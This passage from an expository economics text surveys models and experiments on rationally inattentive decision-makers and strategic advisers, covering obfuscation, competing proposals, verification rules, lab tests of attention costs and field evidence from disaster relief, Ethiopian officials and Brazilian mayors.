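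### An adviser who chooses the reading cost

Flooding and complexification both make a decision harder to understand. Linhares and Monte (2025), in *Strategic Obfuscation*, model this more directly by letting a firm choose how hard it is for a rationally inattentive customer to process information about its product. They find that the firm's choice depends on the customer's prior beliefs and on what she stands to gain or lose. The firm may encourage her to learn a little, so that she keeps buying but makes mistakes.

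An example using the entropy cost and Matějka and McKay's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a customer gains 3 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one. She would buy without reading if she thought the chance of a good one was above 25%, but she thinks it is 20%. Full information is available, and the firm chooses λ, the cost to her of each unit of information she takes in.

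| Reading cost λ | Good products bought | Bad products bought | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 4% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 17% | 29% |
| 4 | 33% | 15% | 19% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The firm sells most when λ is about 1.5. If the information is very easy to read, the customer avoids every bad product. If it is very hard, she doesn't read it and doesn't buy. In between, she reads carelessly. Missing a good product would hurt her three times as much as buying a bad one, so she mostly errs by buying. There are four times as many bad products as good ones, so the firm gains more sales from her mistakes than it loses.

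If the customer were slightly more optimistic and thought the chance of a good product was 30%, the firm could instead set λ at 8, and she would buy everything without reading.

An adviser who wants approval could use the same two strategies. For an official who is inclined to agree, he would write an unreadable file. For a mildly sceptical official, who has to get something from reading, he would write one that she could follow roughly but not exactly. Choosing well would be hard, because he would have to know her prior, the stakes and how difficult prose affects her mistakes.

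### Too many proposals

The discussion so far has involved only one adviser. Adding a rival doesn't always help, even though the rival might expose what the first adviser buried.

Persson first considers two advisers who each want approval for a different scheme. If the official is inclined to refuse a scheme, its adviser loses when his rival attracts her attention. If she is inclined to approve it, he gains, because she has less time to find its flaws.

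She then lets many advisers compete for a place on the decision-maker's reading list. Some have good proposals and an unlimited number have poor ones. It takes effort for an adviser to send a cue, and for the decision-maker to check whether the proposal behind it is good. When sending a cue takes a lot of effort, only advisers with good proposals bother, so the decision-maker can choose among them without checking. As sending gets easier, poor proposals begin to arrive and the decision-maker has to screen them. When sending takes almost no effort, so many poor proposals arrive that the decision-maker gives up screening and picks at random.

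Suppose the official can study one proposal in depth. Studying a good one is worth 1 to her and studying a poor one is worth 0.2. She can find out whether a proposal is good by checking its covering note, which takes effort worth 0.05. The pile always contains ten good proposals and a growing number of poor ones.

| Proposals received | Notes she checks, on average | Her net payoff |
|---|---|---|
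| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.21 |

Once the pile reaches 165 proposals, finding a good one takes more effort than it is worth, so she is very unlikely to study any of the ten good proposals in it. The table takes the size of the pile as given, but in Persson's model the advisers decide whether to enter. She screens only some of the time, since nobody would pay to send a poor proposal if she always caught it.

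Persson compares poor proposals to pollution, because each adviser who sends one ignores the trouble it causes everyone else. If a single adviser owned all the proposals, he would send only as many good ones as the decision-maker could study. Advisers who can spend money on improving a proposal before they send it also stop doing so once the decision-maker stops screening, because a good proposal then has no better chance of selection than a poor one.

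### Two rivals for one contract

A doctor choosing between two drugs also can't read all the relevant research. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, cite an estimate that a doctor would need six hundred hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. The drug companies can't falsify their results, but they can choose how much to reveal and how to present them. In the paper's model, however, two competing companies often reveal as much as the doctor would have asked for.

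The same model can describe two contractors bidding to repair the bridge, one of whom the official has to hire. Each has a 50% chance of being good, independently of the other. A good contractor is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0. Each contractor commits to a signal about himself, which she sees only when she opens his bid. She can read that bid as closely as she likes before deciding whether to open the other. Her attention cost is k times the average squared change in her belief.

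When k = 1 and both contractors disclose everything, she does best to read one bid until she thinks the chance that its contractor is good is either 75% or 25%. She hires him at 75%, and at 25% she hires his rival without reading the rival's bid. She gets a good contractor 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she tosses a coin. The effort of reading lowers her payoff by 0.0625, to about 0.56.

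Suppose the contractor whose bid she opens has written it vaguely. She can put it aside and read the other bid just as closely. Learning that the rival is good is as useful as learning that this one is bad, so her decision is as accurate as before. Each contractor still wins half the time, so the vague one gains nothing.

Jain and Whitmeyer prove that full disclosure by both advisers is an equilibrium only if k is above 0.5 and the prior probability that each is good lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). This range is 25% to 75% at k = 1 and 12.5% to 87.5% at k = 2. Outside it, the decision-maker would want to read about both advisers. The one she read about second could then gain by limiting what she learned, because she would have no unread rival to turn to.

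Full disclosure requires both rivalry and inattention. A single adviser facing an inattentive decision-maker holds something back, as in Wei's model. Two advisers also hold something back if reading takes no effort. If the official opens one bid first and learns for certain that the contractor is bad, she hires his rival. If his bid leaves a very faint hope that he is good, she also reads the rival's bid, since reading takes no effort, and hires him if she learns that the rival is certainly bad. His chance of winning, when she opens his bid first, rises from 50% to almost 75%. When reading takes effort, a faint hope isn't enough to make her open the second bid.

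The contractors disclose everything because she will ignore most of it. At k = 2, she stops reading when she is 62.5% sure and hires a good contractor only 56% of the time, compared with 75% if she could learn the whole truth without effort. Competition gives her all the information she wants given how hard it is for her to read, but it doesn't make reading easier.

There is also always an equilibrium in which neither adviser reveals anything. If she expects both bids to be empty, she opens neither, so she wouldn't notice if one contractor made his bid informative. Jain and Whitmeyer show that the good outcome can survive if she sees both signals before choosing whom to visit, if one adviser starts out looking somewhat better than the other, or if she has an unattractive third option.

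### Why rivalry helps in one model and harms in the other

In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, the official chooses between two known contractors, and no others can enter. In Persson's model, anyone can enter at the going price, so the decision-maker searches for a proposal worth reading with attention that might have gone into reading one. If there were few poor proposals, she might never have to give up screening.

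The models also differ in whether one adviser's information can replace another's. When the official must hire one of two contractors, reading either bid helps her with the same choice. Proposals for a bridge, a school and a bus lane each need a separate decision. If the school's advocate is vague, reading more about the bus lane won't tell her whether to build the school.

Finally, the contractors start out looking equally good. Advisers in Persson's inbox know whether their proposals are good or poor, and the official has to spend effort to find out. The contractors have no such private knowledge when they choose their signals, so she learns nothing about their quality from the fact that they have bid.

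A public tender for one contract resembles Persson's model while the official is drawing up the shortlist, and Jain and Whitmeyer's model once two similar firms are left. More bidders could therefore make the first stage worse without improving the second.

### Limits on access

A decision-maker who knows how advisers will behave can set rules before any file arrives. Persson suggests that the decision-maker may want to limit access to her attention, even though this leaves her with fewer options.

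In the example with the pile of proposals, a fee that kept out every poor proposal would raise her payoff from 0.21 to 1. Capping the number of proposals wouldn't work, because if she accepted only the first 20 of 1,000, the share of good ones would still be about 1%. The limit has to discourage poor proposals more than good ones. A fee or a demanding application form can do this if advisers with good proposals expect to gain more from a hearing.

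If the charge is too high, it deters good proposals too. It also favours advisers with money or staff over those who have only good ideas, but the model leaves out this difference in resources.

A cap on length works better against a single adviser who floods the official with annexes. If she allows only three, and one must be the annex that matters, she is sure to read it. But some schemes have five relevant annexes, so the cap forces the adviser to leave out two, and he will choose which two unless she also specifies the topics he must cover.

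### One claim to check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, models a decision-maker who can verify only one of an adviser's claims. The adviser knows everything relevant and wants her to approve his request. She sets a rule that determines which claim she will check, based on what he tells her, and what result will persuade her. She wants to approve as few bad requests and refuse as few good ones as possible.

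Suppose a scheme has a safety score and a value score, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and deserves approval if the two add up to at least 1. A decision-maker who checks neither score is wrong half the time. If she always checks safety and approves schemes that score above 0.5 on it, she is wrong 25% of the time.

She can do better by letting the adviser choose which score she checks, provided she raises the pass mark. He will choose the higher one. If she keeps the pass mark at 0.5, she is still wrong 25% of the time, because many schemes that fall short overall have one score above 0.5. The best pass mark is two-thirds, which makes her wrong only one time in six. She also has no reason to break this rule once she has seen the score, because a scheme whose higher score is just below two-thirds is slightly more likely than not to fall short overall.

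The rule predictably passes some undeserving schemes, such as one that scores 0.7 and 0.1, and rejects some deserving ones, such as one that scores 0.6 on both. Advisers who knew the rule would also have reason to design lopsided schemes, with one excellent feature and little else. The example doesn't allow for this because it takes the scores as given. Glazer and Rubinstein found that in other cases the official does better to choose at random which claim to check, so that the adviser can't count on her checking his strongest.

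### Attention to a few tasks

In *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) consider how an organisation should divide its attention among several tasks. The person in charge of each task sees local news and can adapt to it, but the tasks will be poorly coordinated unless the others hear about the change and adjust. Alternatively, everyone can follow a plan agreed in advance, which requires no communication but ignores the news.

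They find that when attention is scarce and coordination matters, the organisation should concentrate on a few tasks and give the others none, even if all the tasks are equally important. Attention is worth more when it goes to someone who adapts a lot, because others need to know what that person is doing. A person can also adapt more when others are paying attention. Someone who gets little attention has to stick closely to the plan, so others gain little by listening to that person.

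The share of local news that a task responds to is

α = φ/(φ + β(n − 1)(1 − r))

Here φ is the importance of adapting, β is the importance of staying coordinated, n is the number of tasks and r is the chance that others learn what is being done on the task. With t units of attention, r = 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is now the speed of communication. The organisation's profit rises in proportion to the sum of α over all tasks.

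Suppose an organisation has five equally important tasks and 2 units of attention, with φ = 1, β(n − 1) = 9 and λ = 1. If it divides its attention equally, each task responds to 14% of its local news, for a total of 0.71. If one task gets all the attention, that task responds to 45% and the other four to 10% each, for a total of 0.85. With 5 units, focusing on two tasks is best, and with 10 units, focusing on three is best.

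Under this policy, the official might discuss bridges case by case and leave street lighting, parking and road signs to standing rules. Those departments would become less responsive. With 2 units of attention, decisions on the four neglected tasks respond to 10% of the relevant news instead of 14%. If the tasks differ in importance, a small change in their ranking can also move a department from the favoured group to the neglected one, and it loses all of the official's attention at once.

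Everyone in Dessein and colleagues' model wants the organisation to succeed. But an adviser with his own agenda could exploit a fixed focus by putting an awkward decision in a department that the official has said she won't examine. She could deter this by inspecting a few of the neglected files at random, but that would take attention away from the bridges.

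## Laboratory experiments on attention and persuasion

The models of attention management assume that the decision-maker weighs the effort of reading against the benefit of a better decision and understands what her adviser is doing. They also assume that the adviser can design a good signal and stick to it. Economists have tested these assumptions in laboratory and online experiments, usually one at a time.

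### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students at New York University and Columbia a screen with 100 red and blue balls. In the simplest version, the students knew that either 49 or 51 of the balls were red. They then chose between options whose payoffs depended on which it was. They could look for as long as they liked, so anyone willing to count could get every question right. A few did, but most preferred to make mistakes. (The figures below come from the 2018 draft. Dean and Neligh's journal version, published in 2023, reaches the same main conclusions.)

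One experiment tested Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Each of 28 students answered 75 questions of two kinds, and the points they earned gave them a chance of winning $20. In the first kind, they could take 50 points for certain or gamble on an option worth 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 52 or 55 if there were 51. They had little reason to look closely, since the gamble could gain them only a few points. In the second kind, they could also pick an option worth 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51.

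The new option made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and students who found that 51 were red then had a reason to take the old gamble. When 51 were red, students took that gamble 28% of the time without the new option and 56% with it. People with noisy preferences, or whose perception is equally accurate whatever the stakes, wouldn't behave this way.

In another experiment, 52 students only had to say which of the two states was the true one. A correct answer gave them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, and they answered 50 questions at each reward level. They were right 67% of the time at the lowest reward and 75% at the highest. For 81% of the students, Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from the general theory, which requires that people use what they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate as the reward rises.

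A reward 19 times as large raised accuracy by eight percentage points. This result counts against a fixed capacity for attention, which would keep accuracy the same at every reward. It therefore supports an assumption behind the well-meaning adviser's case for withholding information, that the reader can be induced to read more. But the gain was small for such a large increase in reward, so getting her to read more may be difficult.

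The students also differed a great deal. Some were close to 50% accurate at both the lowest and the highest reward, some were close to 100% at both, and others became much more accurate as the reward rose. An adviser who has to write one report for all of them can't choose a rate of misreporting that suits everyone.

### Where the entropy formula fails

Mutual information, the usual measure of attention cost, predicts a much stronger response to rewards than observed. If someone is right 67% of the time when 5 points are at stake, Matějka and McKay's formula implies that she will be right almost every time when 95 are at stake. The quadratic cost in the weight-limit example fits even worse, because it implies that she will be certain of the answer once about 15 points are at stake.

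Averaging over people with very different attention costs can make a group look less responsive to rewards than its members are, so Dean and Neligh compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, the student improved significantly less than a mutual-information cost predicts, and in 8 the student improved significantly more. The other 147 showed no significant departure from the prediction, so the formula describes many people poorly, but not everyone.

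The third experiment varied the prior. For each of 54 students, a correct answer was worth $10, and the chance that one particular answer was correct ranged from 50% to 85%. The students mostly took these odds into account. But the theory also predicts that a person who starts out confident enough will choose the likelier answer without looking, like the official who left the bridge file closed because she was already more than 88% sure. Among the students who the theory predicted would stop looking, only about 30% always gave the likelier answer.

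This holds for every posterior-separable cost, so replacing entropy with another such measure wouldn't fix the problem. The laboratory setting may partly explain the result. Students who finished early had to wait for everyone else, so they had little to gain by not looking, whereas an official with a full inbox has more reason to leave a file unread.

In the last experiment, 23 students had to say whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range centred on 50. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50. With a mutual-information cost, 60 red balls should instead be no easier to classify than 51, because the correct answer and the reward are the same.

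If similar things are harder to tell apart, how an adviser presents a fact can matter even when the fact stays the same. Bloedel and Segal assume in their main model that presentation can't matter. The experiment used balls on a screen rather than written reports, but its result makes that assumption less plausible.

Dean and Neligh's data best fit a model of attention that makes neighbouring states harder to distinguish and allows a slower response to incentives. This also affects the weight-limit example, in which telling "raise" from "lower" took as much attention as telling "raise" from "leave it alone". If opposite extremes are easier to tell apart, the official has even more reason to learn only the direction. The problem that attention management tries to solve may then be more common than the example suggests, but the adviser couldn't rely on the example's thresholds or misreporting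 rates.

### What people will pay to make attention easier

A decision-maker can correctly judge whether reading is worth the effort only if she knows how much effort it will take and how much it will help. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested this judgment by asking what people would pay for tools that make it easier to be attentive.

Suppose a reminder raises your chance of finishing a task by 29 percentage points. If the reward for finishing goes up by a dollar, the reminder should be worth about 29 cents more to you. Some people find reminders annoying and would pay nothing for them, but the annoyance doesn't depend on the reward. Bronchetti and colleagues therefore looked at how much people's offers for reminders rose with the reward, rather than at how high the offers were.

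In one experiment, Bronchetti and colleagues recruited 2,306 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers could earn a bonus of $3, $4, $11 or $12 by completing a survey that opened between two days and six weeks later. Three reminder emails raised completion by 29 percentage points when the bonus was low and by 16 when it was high. For each extra dollar of bonus, the workers should therefore have offered about 29 cents more for the emails when the bonus was low and 16 cents more when it was high, but they offered only 7 and 2 cents more. The researchers estimate that people underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%.

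People might be bad at predicting what they will forget weeks later, so another experiment used a task they could do immediately. On the research website Prolific, 1,465 participants looked at images of 100 sums, some correct and some incorrect (such as 10 + 12 = 23), and said which kind was more common. They could pay for an easier version, which had either only ten sums or 100 sums split much less evenly between correct and incorrect.

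| Easier version | Gain in accuracy | Rise in offer per extra dollar of reward, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sums | 19 points | 10 cents | 3 cents |
| Lopsided split | 26 points | −1 cent | 3 cents |

The offers should have risen by about 19 and 26 cents. Practice didn't help. Offers for the short version became less accurate in the second round, mainly among people who had learned that they did at least as well on the long version as on the short one. They seem to have given too much weight to a few lucky answers.

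Bronchetti and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni of six colleges near Philadelphia who enrolled in an eight-week online coding course. Participants could use a tool that put lessons in their calendars. They again seemed to undervalue it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they valued it correctly.

These findings weaken one objection to well-meaning advisers who withhold information. In the models, withholding always leaves the decision-maker worse off by her own weighing of effort and accuracy, and she never weighs them wrongly. Real people evidently make some mistakes about their own attention. But people who undervalue a reminder don't necessarily read too little, and the experiments don't show that anyone would be better off if an adviser overrode her choice. They more directly support making files easier to read without being asked,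 because the reader may not realise how much it would help her.

### Readers who face someone with a motive

Unlike the ball-counting tasks, the experiment in *Rational Inattention in Games* (Almog and Martin, 2024) included a second party with a stake in the decision. A seller who knew a product's value made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer then had to work out what the product was worth. The experimenters varied how much the seller received if the buyer refused. When this amount was higher, sellers asked for a high price more often, and buyers responded by making fewer mistakes about products of a given value. Buyers therefore seem to have paid more attention when the seller had more reason to overcharge, although a mutual-information cost couldn't fully explain the change.

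Spurlino found much less strategic thinking in a different game. Two players each had to decide how carefully to examine a possible deal. The best choice depended partly on how often the other player would mistakenly accept a bad deal or reject a good one, but players almost entirely ignored how well informed the other was. When Spurlino told them how the other player behaved, they adjusted their own attention sensibly, so their difficulty was mostly in predicting that behavior. Guessing how much someone else has read is probably harder than noticing a high price.

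An official needs both skills, because her adviser's report depends on what he expects her to notice. The adviser needs them too. For example, a prosecutor who can't predict how carefully the judge will read won't know how accurate to make his investigation.

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin required advisers to report their private information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. (The number 7, for instance, can be written as 12 − 9 + 4.) Advisers chose complex reports more than half the time. This benefited them because decision-makers made systematic mistakes about what the complex reports meant. The paper's analysis suggests that decision-makers either didn't see why an adviser would make a report complicated or overestimated their own ability to work it out.

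In Persson's model, flooding works only when the adviser doesn't know what the decision-maker will conclude from the buried fact. The advisers in *Complex Disclosure* knew their own information and still gained from obscuring it, so flooding may work in more situations than the model allows. The experiment gives regulators a reason to regulate the format of a disclosure as well as its accuracy.

Readers also have difficulty interpreting an adviser's silence. If advisers can withhold their scores but can't lie about them, those with the best scores should reveal them. Those with the next best should then do the same, to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on until only those with the worst possible score stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that advisers disclosed favourable information but withheld less favourable information.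 Decision-makers weren't suspicious enough of the silence, so advisers benefited from withholding.

Even people who can understand a difficult report may decide not to read it. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players did better by making the same choice as others, as traders do when a share is worth whatever the next buyer will pay. Players who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to analyse it when they needed to match the others, especially if they thought the others wouldn't understand it.

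An adviser's promise of information may also change how much research decision-makers do themselves. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports an experiment in which expecting free information later led people to do more research of their own if one answer already looked more likely, and less if both looked equally likely.

The bridge example shows why this can be rational. Suppose the official is 80% sure that the bridge is sound, and any single inspection is right 75% of the time. After one bad inspection she would still be 57% sure, so she has no reason to order one on its own. But if her adviser has promised an inspection too, her own becomes useful, because she would close the bridge after two bad results. If she starts at 50%, one inspection gives her 75% accuracy and a second doesn't improve it, so she can rely on his. A well-meaning adviser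 who wants her to investigate might therefore do better by announcing his report in advance only when she has a strong opinion.

### Advisers who can bind themselves

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, brought the prosecutor's problem into the laboratory with 384 undergraduates at New York University. An urn contained two blue balls and one red one, and the computer drew one of them. The decision-maker won $2 by guessing its colour, while the adviser won $2 whenever she guessed red. Each student kept one role for 25 rounds and met a new partner at random in each. Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds, after the students had had time to learn. (The figures are from the working paper. The journal version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2022.)

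Before the draw, the adviser used sliders to set how often each message would be sent for each colour of ball, and the decision-maker saw these settings. After seeing the ball, the adviser could secretly change them. The computer used the original settings with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and a higher probability meant a stronger commitment to them.

Some advisers could lie about the colour. With full commitment, they should follow the prosecutor's strategy and always report a red ball as red, but also report half the blue balls as red, which makes a report of "red" just convincing enough.

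Other advisers could name the true colour or send an empty message, but couldn't lie. With full commitment, they can do equally well by sending the empty message for every red ball, even though this hides good news, and for half the blue ones. An empty message then has the same effect as "red" did before. An adviser without commitment would reveal every red ball, and the decision-maker could then infer that an empty message meant blue.

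The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational decision-maker would make from the adviser's messages. A value of 1 means she would always know the colour, and 0 means the messages would be useless to her.

| Commitment | Lying possible: predicted | Lying possible: observed | No lying: predicted | No lying: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
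| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made messages more informative when advisers could lie and less informative when they couldn't. Decision-makers also responded to commitment. When the announced settings made red more likely than not after a "red" message, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the settings were certain to apply than if they had only a 20% chance of applying.

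The biggest failure is in the last row, where the rules on lying should make no difference. Advisers who couldn't lie revealed far more than was good for them. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to *commitment blindness*, in which some advisers use the strategy that would be best if they had no commitment. These advisers reveal every red ball when they can't lie, and always report red when they can.

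The apparent shortfall among advisers who could lie is less certain. A message that leaves the decision-maker 49% sure of red adds nothing to this correlation, because she would still guess blue. Fréchette and colleagues also measured the average gap between beliefs after red and blue draws, which was predicted to be 0.25. By that measure, fully committed advisers who could lie conveyed slightly more than predicted (0.30), and those who couldn't lie still conveyed far more (0.69).

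Advisers may struggle partly because they have to design a strategy from nothing. Fréchette and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Nguyen (2017) in which advisers picked from a short list of ready-made strategies, and a large fraction chose well given how decision-makers behaved. A government department with standard reporting rules may be more like Nguyen's advisers than like students designing a strategy with sliders.

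Commitment blindness could also affect an adviser who wants to help. To get the official to keep reading, he has to follow a rule that sometimes requires him to report "leave the limit alone" when he knows it should change. If people find it hard to hide good news even when hiding it would profit them, they may also find it hard to follow this rule. But no adviser in the urn experiment shared the decision-maker's goals, so the experiment can't show whether helpful advisers have this difficulty.

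### From the urn to the office

All these designs make the adviser's problem unusually clear. In the urn experiment, the decision-maker knows there are two blue balls and one red, and sees the adviser's rule as percentages on a screen. The official with the bridge file knows much less about her adviser, and the experiments can't show how well she would work out his rule from experience.

The stakes are also small. Dean and Neligh paid for only one question in each session, so in the experiment with four rewards, a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest level and 19 cents at the highest. People who hardly react to that difference might still read much more carefully when a mistake could make a bridge collapse. The task is also artificial, since whether there are 49 red balls is unrelated to anything a student already knows or cares about. An official has expert knowledge,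 colleagues to consult, a career to protect, and opinions that may make her read some pages less fairly than others.

Students and online workers may also differ from officials in ways that are hard to predict. Officials have practice in reading what interested parties send them, but practice doesn't always correct mistakes about attention, as Bronchetti and colleagues found with their participants.

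### Testing whether withholding helps

None of these experiments has an adviser withhold information to make a decision-maker read the rest more carefully. One of the closest, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018), studies Glazer and Rubinstein's problem, in which the decision-maker can check only one of two claims. It compares a version in which she chose which claim to check with one in which the adviser chose. She was more likely to see his best evidence when he chose, but her payoff didn't differ significantly. The rules of the game limited what she could check, so the experiment doesn't show how she would have divided her own attention.

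A direct test of whether withholding information helps would need at least three states, because in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, withholding never helps when there are only two. The urn experiment and most of Dean and Neligh's experiments therefore could not have shown a benefit from withholding, even if they had included a well-meaning adviser.

An experimenter could turn the weight-limit example into such a test. Participants would estimate a quantity with three possible values, and their reward would fall with the square of their error. Some would get a complete report that took effort to read. Others would get a report that called a few extreme values "middle", and they would be told the rule it followed. If the model is right, the second group should make smaller errors.

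The participants should also be willing to pay to switch to the complete report, because it would let them do less work. Testing this would help distinguish attention management from ordinary simplification. If people made better decisions with the restricted report and also preferred it, the restriction would probably have made the report easier to read, and the model's account of why withholding works would be wrong. Bronchetti and colleagues' results suggest that people may misjudge which report is less work until they have tried both, which would complicate the test.

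The experimenter would also have to measure how much effort attention takes for each participant before choosing the rule. In the weight-limit example, misjudging that effort slightly made the adviser's rule worse than full disclosure, and the students who counted red balls differed from one another by far more. A single rule for everyone could therefore fail on average even if the theory were correct for each person.

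## Field evidence on officials, investors and voters

Officials and investors face much larger stakes than people in a laboratory, but researchers can't observe how closely they read. Economists have therefore looked for events that distract from a decision but are unrelated to its merits. They have also sent information to some officials and not to others. Such studies can show that attention is scarce. It is harder to show that people ration their attention sensibly, or that somebody took advantage of them.

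### Disasters that miss the evening news

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. The same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief to the storm's victims. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks reported that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

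In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether such cases were typical. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them, and the evening news covered about 10%. Comparing covered and uncovered disasters would prove little, since the worst disasters attract both news coverage and aid. The researchers needed something that kept disasters off the news without changing how much help the victims needed.

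They used two such things, the Olympic Games and *news pressure*. News pressure is the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gives to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster, and is usually about 8 minutes. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three items took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. The Olympics lowered the chance of coverage by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

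If 4 disasters in 100 lose their coverage and 3 lose their relief, then relief must have depended on coverage for roughly three-quarters of the disasters that lost coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the share at around 70%, with a wide margin of error. Their estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks would report on a slow news day but not on a busy one. Across all disasters, they think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points.

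Coverage could affect relief even if the ambassador already knew about the storm. Viewers who see a disaster may lobby for aid, politicians may want credit for acting on something voters have seen, and officials may take coverage as a sign that the public cares. Eisensee and Strömberg can't separate these explanations, and in all of them the scarce attention is largely the public's. They also considered whether big events distract the officials themselves. Officials are unlikely to declare more disasters just because other news is slow, so Eisensee and Strömberg left out the third of cases in each year with the highest news pressure. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, although it became much less precise.

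The results also don't show that anyone chose rationally what to attend to. The half-hour broadcast resembles the fixed capacity in Sims's original model, since it can't expand on a busy day. Editors decide what fills it, and their choices would be a strange way to allocate aid. A food shortage has to kill about 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic disaster to have the same chance of coverage. The editors influenced American aid, though presumably without trying to.

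### What officials know about their own districts

The official with the bridge file at least has the file. Rogger and Somani (2018), in *Hierarchy and Information*, asked 1,831 Ethiopian officials in 382 public organisations about basic facts on which their work depended, such as how many people lived in a district or how many children went to school there. They then compared the answers with census and administrative data. (The figures here come from the working paper. Rogger and Somani published the journal version in 2023.)

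Only 22% of officials estimated the district's population to within 20%, and half were off by 50% or more. They did no better in their own fields, where 62% were off by at least 50% (on questions about education for education officials, for example). If officials divided money in proportion to their population estimates, a district whose population they overestimated by the 75th percentile error would get 30% more than its fair share.

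Ignorance on this scale could simply mean that the figures were hard to get. To test this, Rogger and Somani had the government send the correct data to a random selection of organisations in an ordinary official circular, usually about two weeks before the survey. In their main estimate, which adjusts for the question, the region and the official's position, the circular reduced errors by 0.28 of a standard deviation. Without these adjustments, officials who had received the circular were no more accurate than the others, so the size of the effect is less certain than the random selection might suggest.

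The circular reduced errors by as much as 0.87 of a standard deviation in offices where managers made little use of information to monitor work. It had no detectable effect in roughly the best-monitored 40% of offices, apparently because officials there had already found out what they needed to know. Among officials who hadn't received special help, those in the districts knew more about their districts than central officials did, but only where managers valued information, and they had no such advantage in the worst-monitored offices.

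This is some of the better field evidence that people choose how much to learn. Officials learned more when someone rewarded them for knowing things, and the circular had the most effect where they had little reason to look the figures up. But Rogger and Somani didn't assign management practices at random, and well-managed offices may also recruit more diligent people or keep better records.

Many students in Dean and Neligh's laboratory kept looking when the theory predicted they would stop, but they had little else to do. Officials have other work, and most of those with little reason to learn a district's population didn't know it.

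Making information easier to read doesn't always help. Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Know, Don't Care?*, ran three experiments with local officials in Ethiopia, who knew little about what the public wanted. When the researchers told them about local conditions and citizens' preferences, the officials changed neither their beliefs nor their policies. They also showed little interest in getting the information. This indifference could be rational, because an official who expects to do the same thing whatever citizens prefer has no reason to find out what they prefer. If so, a shorter or clearer briefing wouldn't change it.

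*What Politicians Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a forthcoming paper, reports that information about communities' needs also changed how politicians allocated spending. Some of the effects were strongest in remote and thinly populated places. Perhaps politicians there had more freedom to act on what they learned, or more reason to.

### What mayors will pay to know

Brazilian mayors have wide powers over local policy, and an experiment found that many of them want research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early-childhood programmes. The officials received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see a study's findings. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36.

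They didn't always judge correctly which findings were worth having. They offered only 9% more for large studies than for small ones, but gave the large studies 53% more weight once they had seen the results. Participants in Bronchetti and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake by offering too little for tools that would make them more attentive.

The extra weight that officials gave to larger studies was probably still too small. One study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Hjort and colleagues calculate that, if the studies differed only in size, a perfectly rational reader should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight relative to her earlier opinion. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

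The smaller studies in the experiment happened to report larger benefits, so an adviser who wanted a programme approved could pass on only those. Every number would be accurate, but many officials wouldn't discount the results enough for the studies' size. Hjort and colleagues didn't test this tactic, since they told officials the size of each study and chose at random which ones to offer.

A second experiment tested whether research affects policy. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what the letters should say and how much they had increased payments in earlier trials. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. The rest went to other sessions or met fellow politicians.

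The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the comparison group sent reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, although the uncertainty range runs from almost zero to about 20 points. The average gain was about 4 points across all the mayors invited, including those who did not attend. The mayors' tax officials also gave more accurate estimates of how well reminders work, so the information had spread beyond those who attended.

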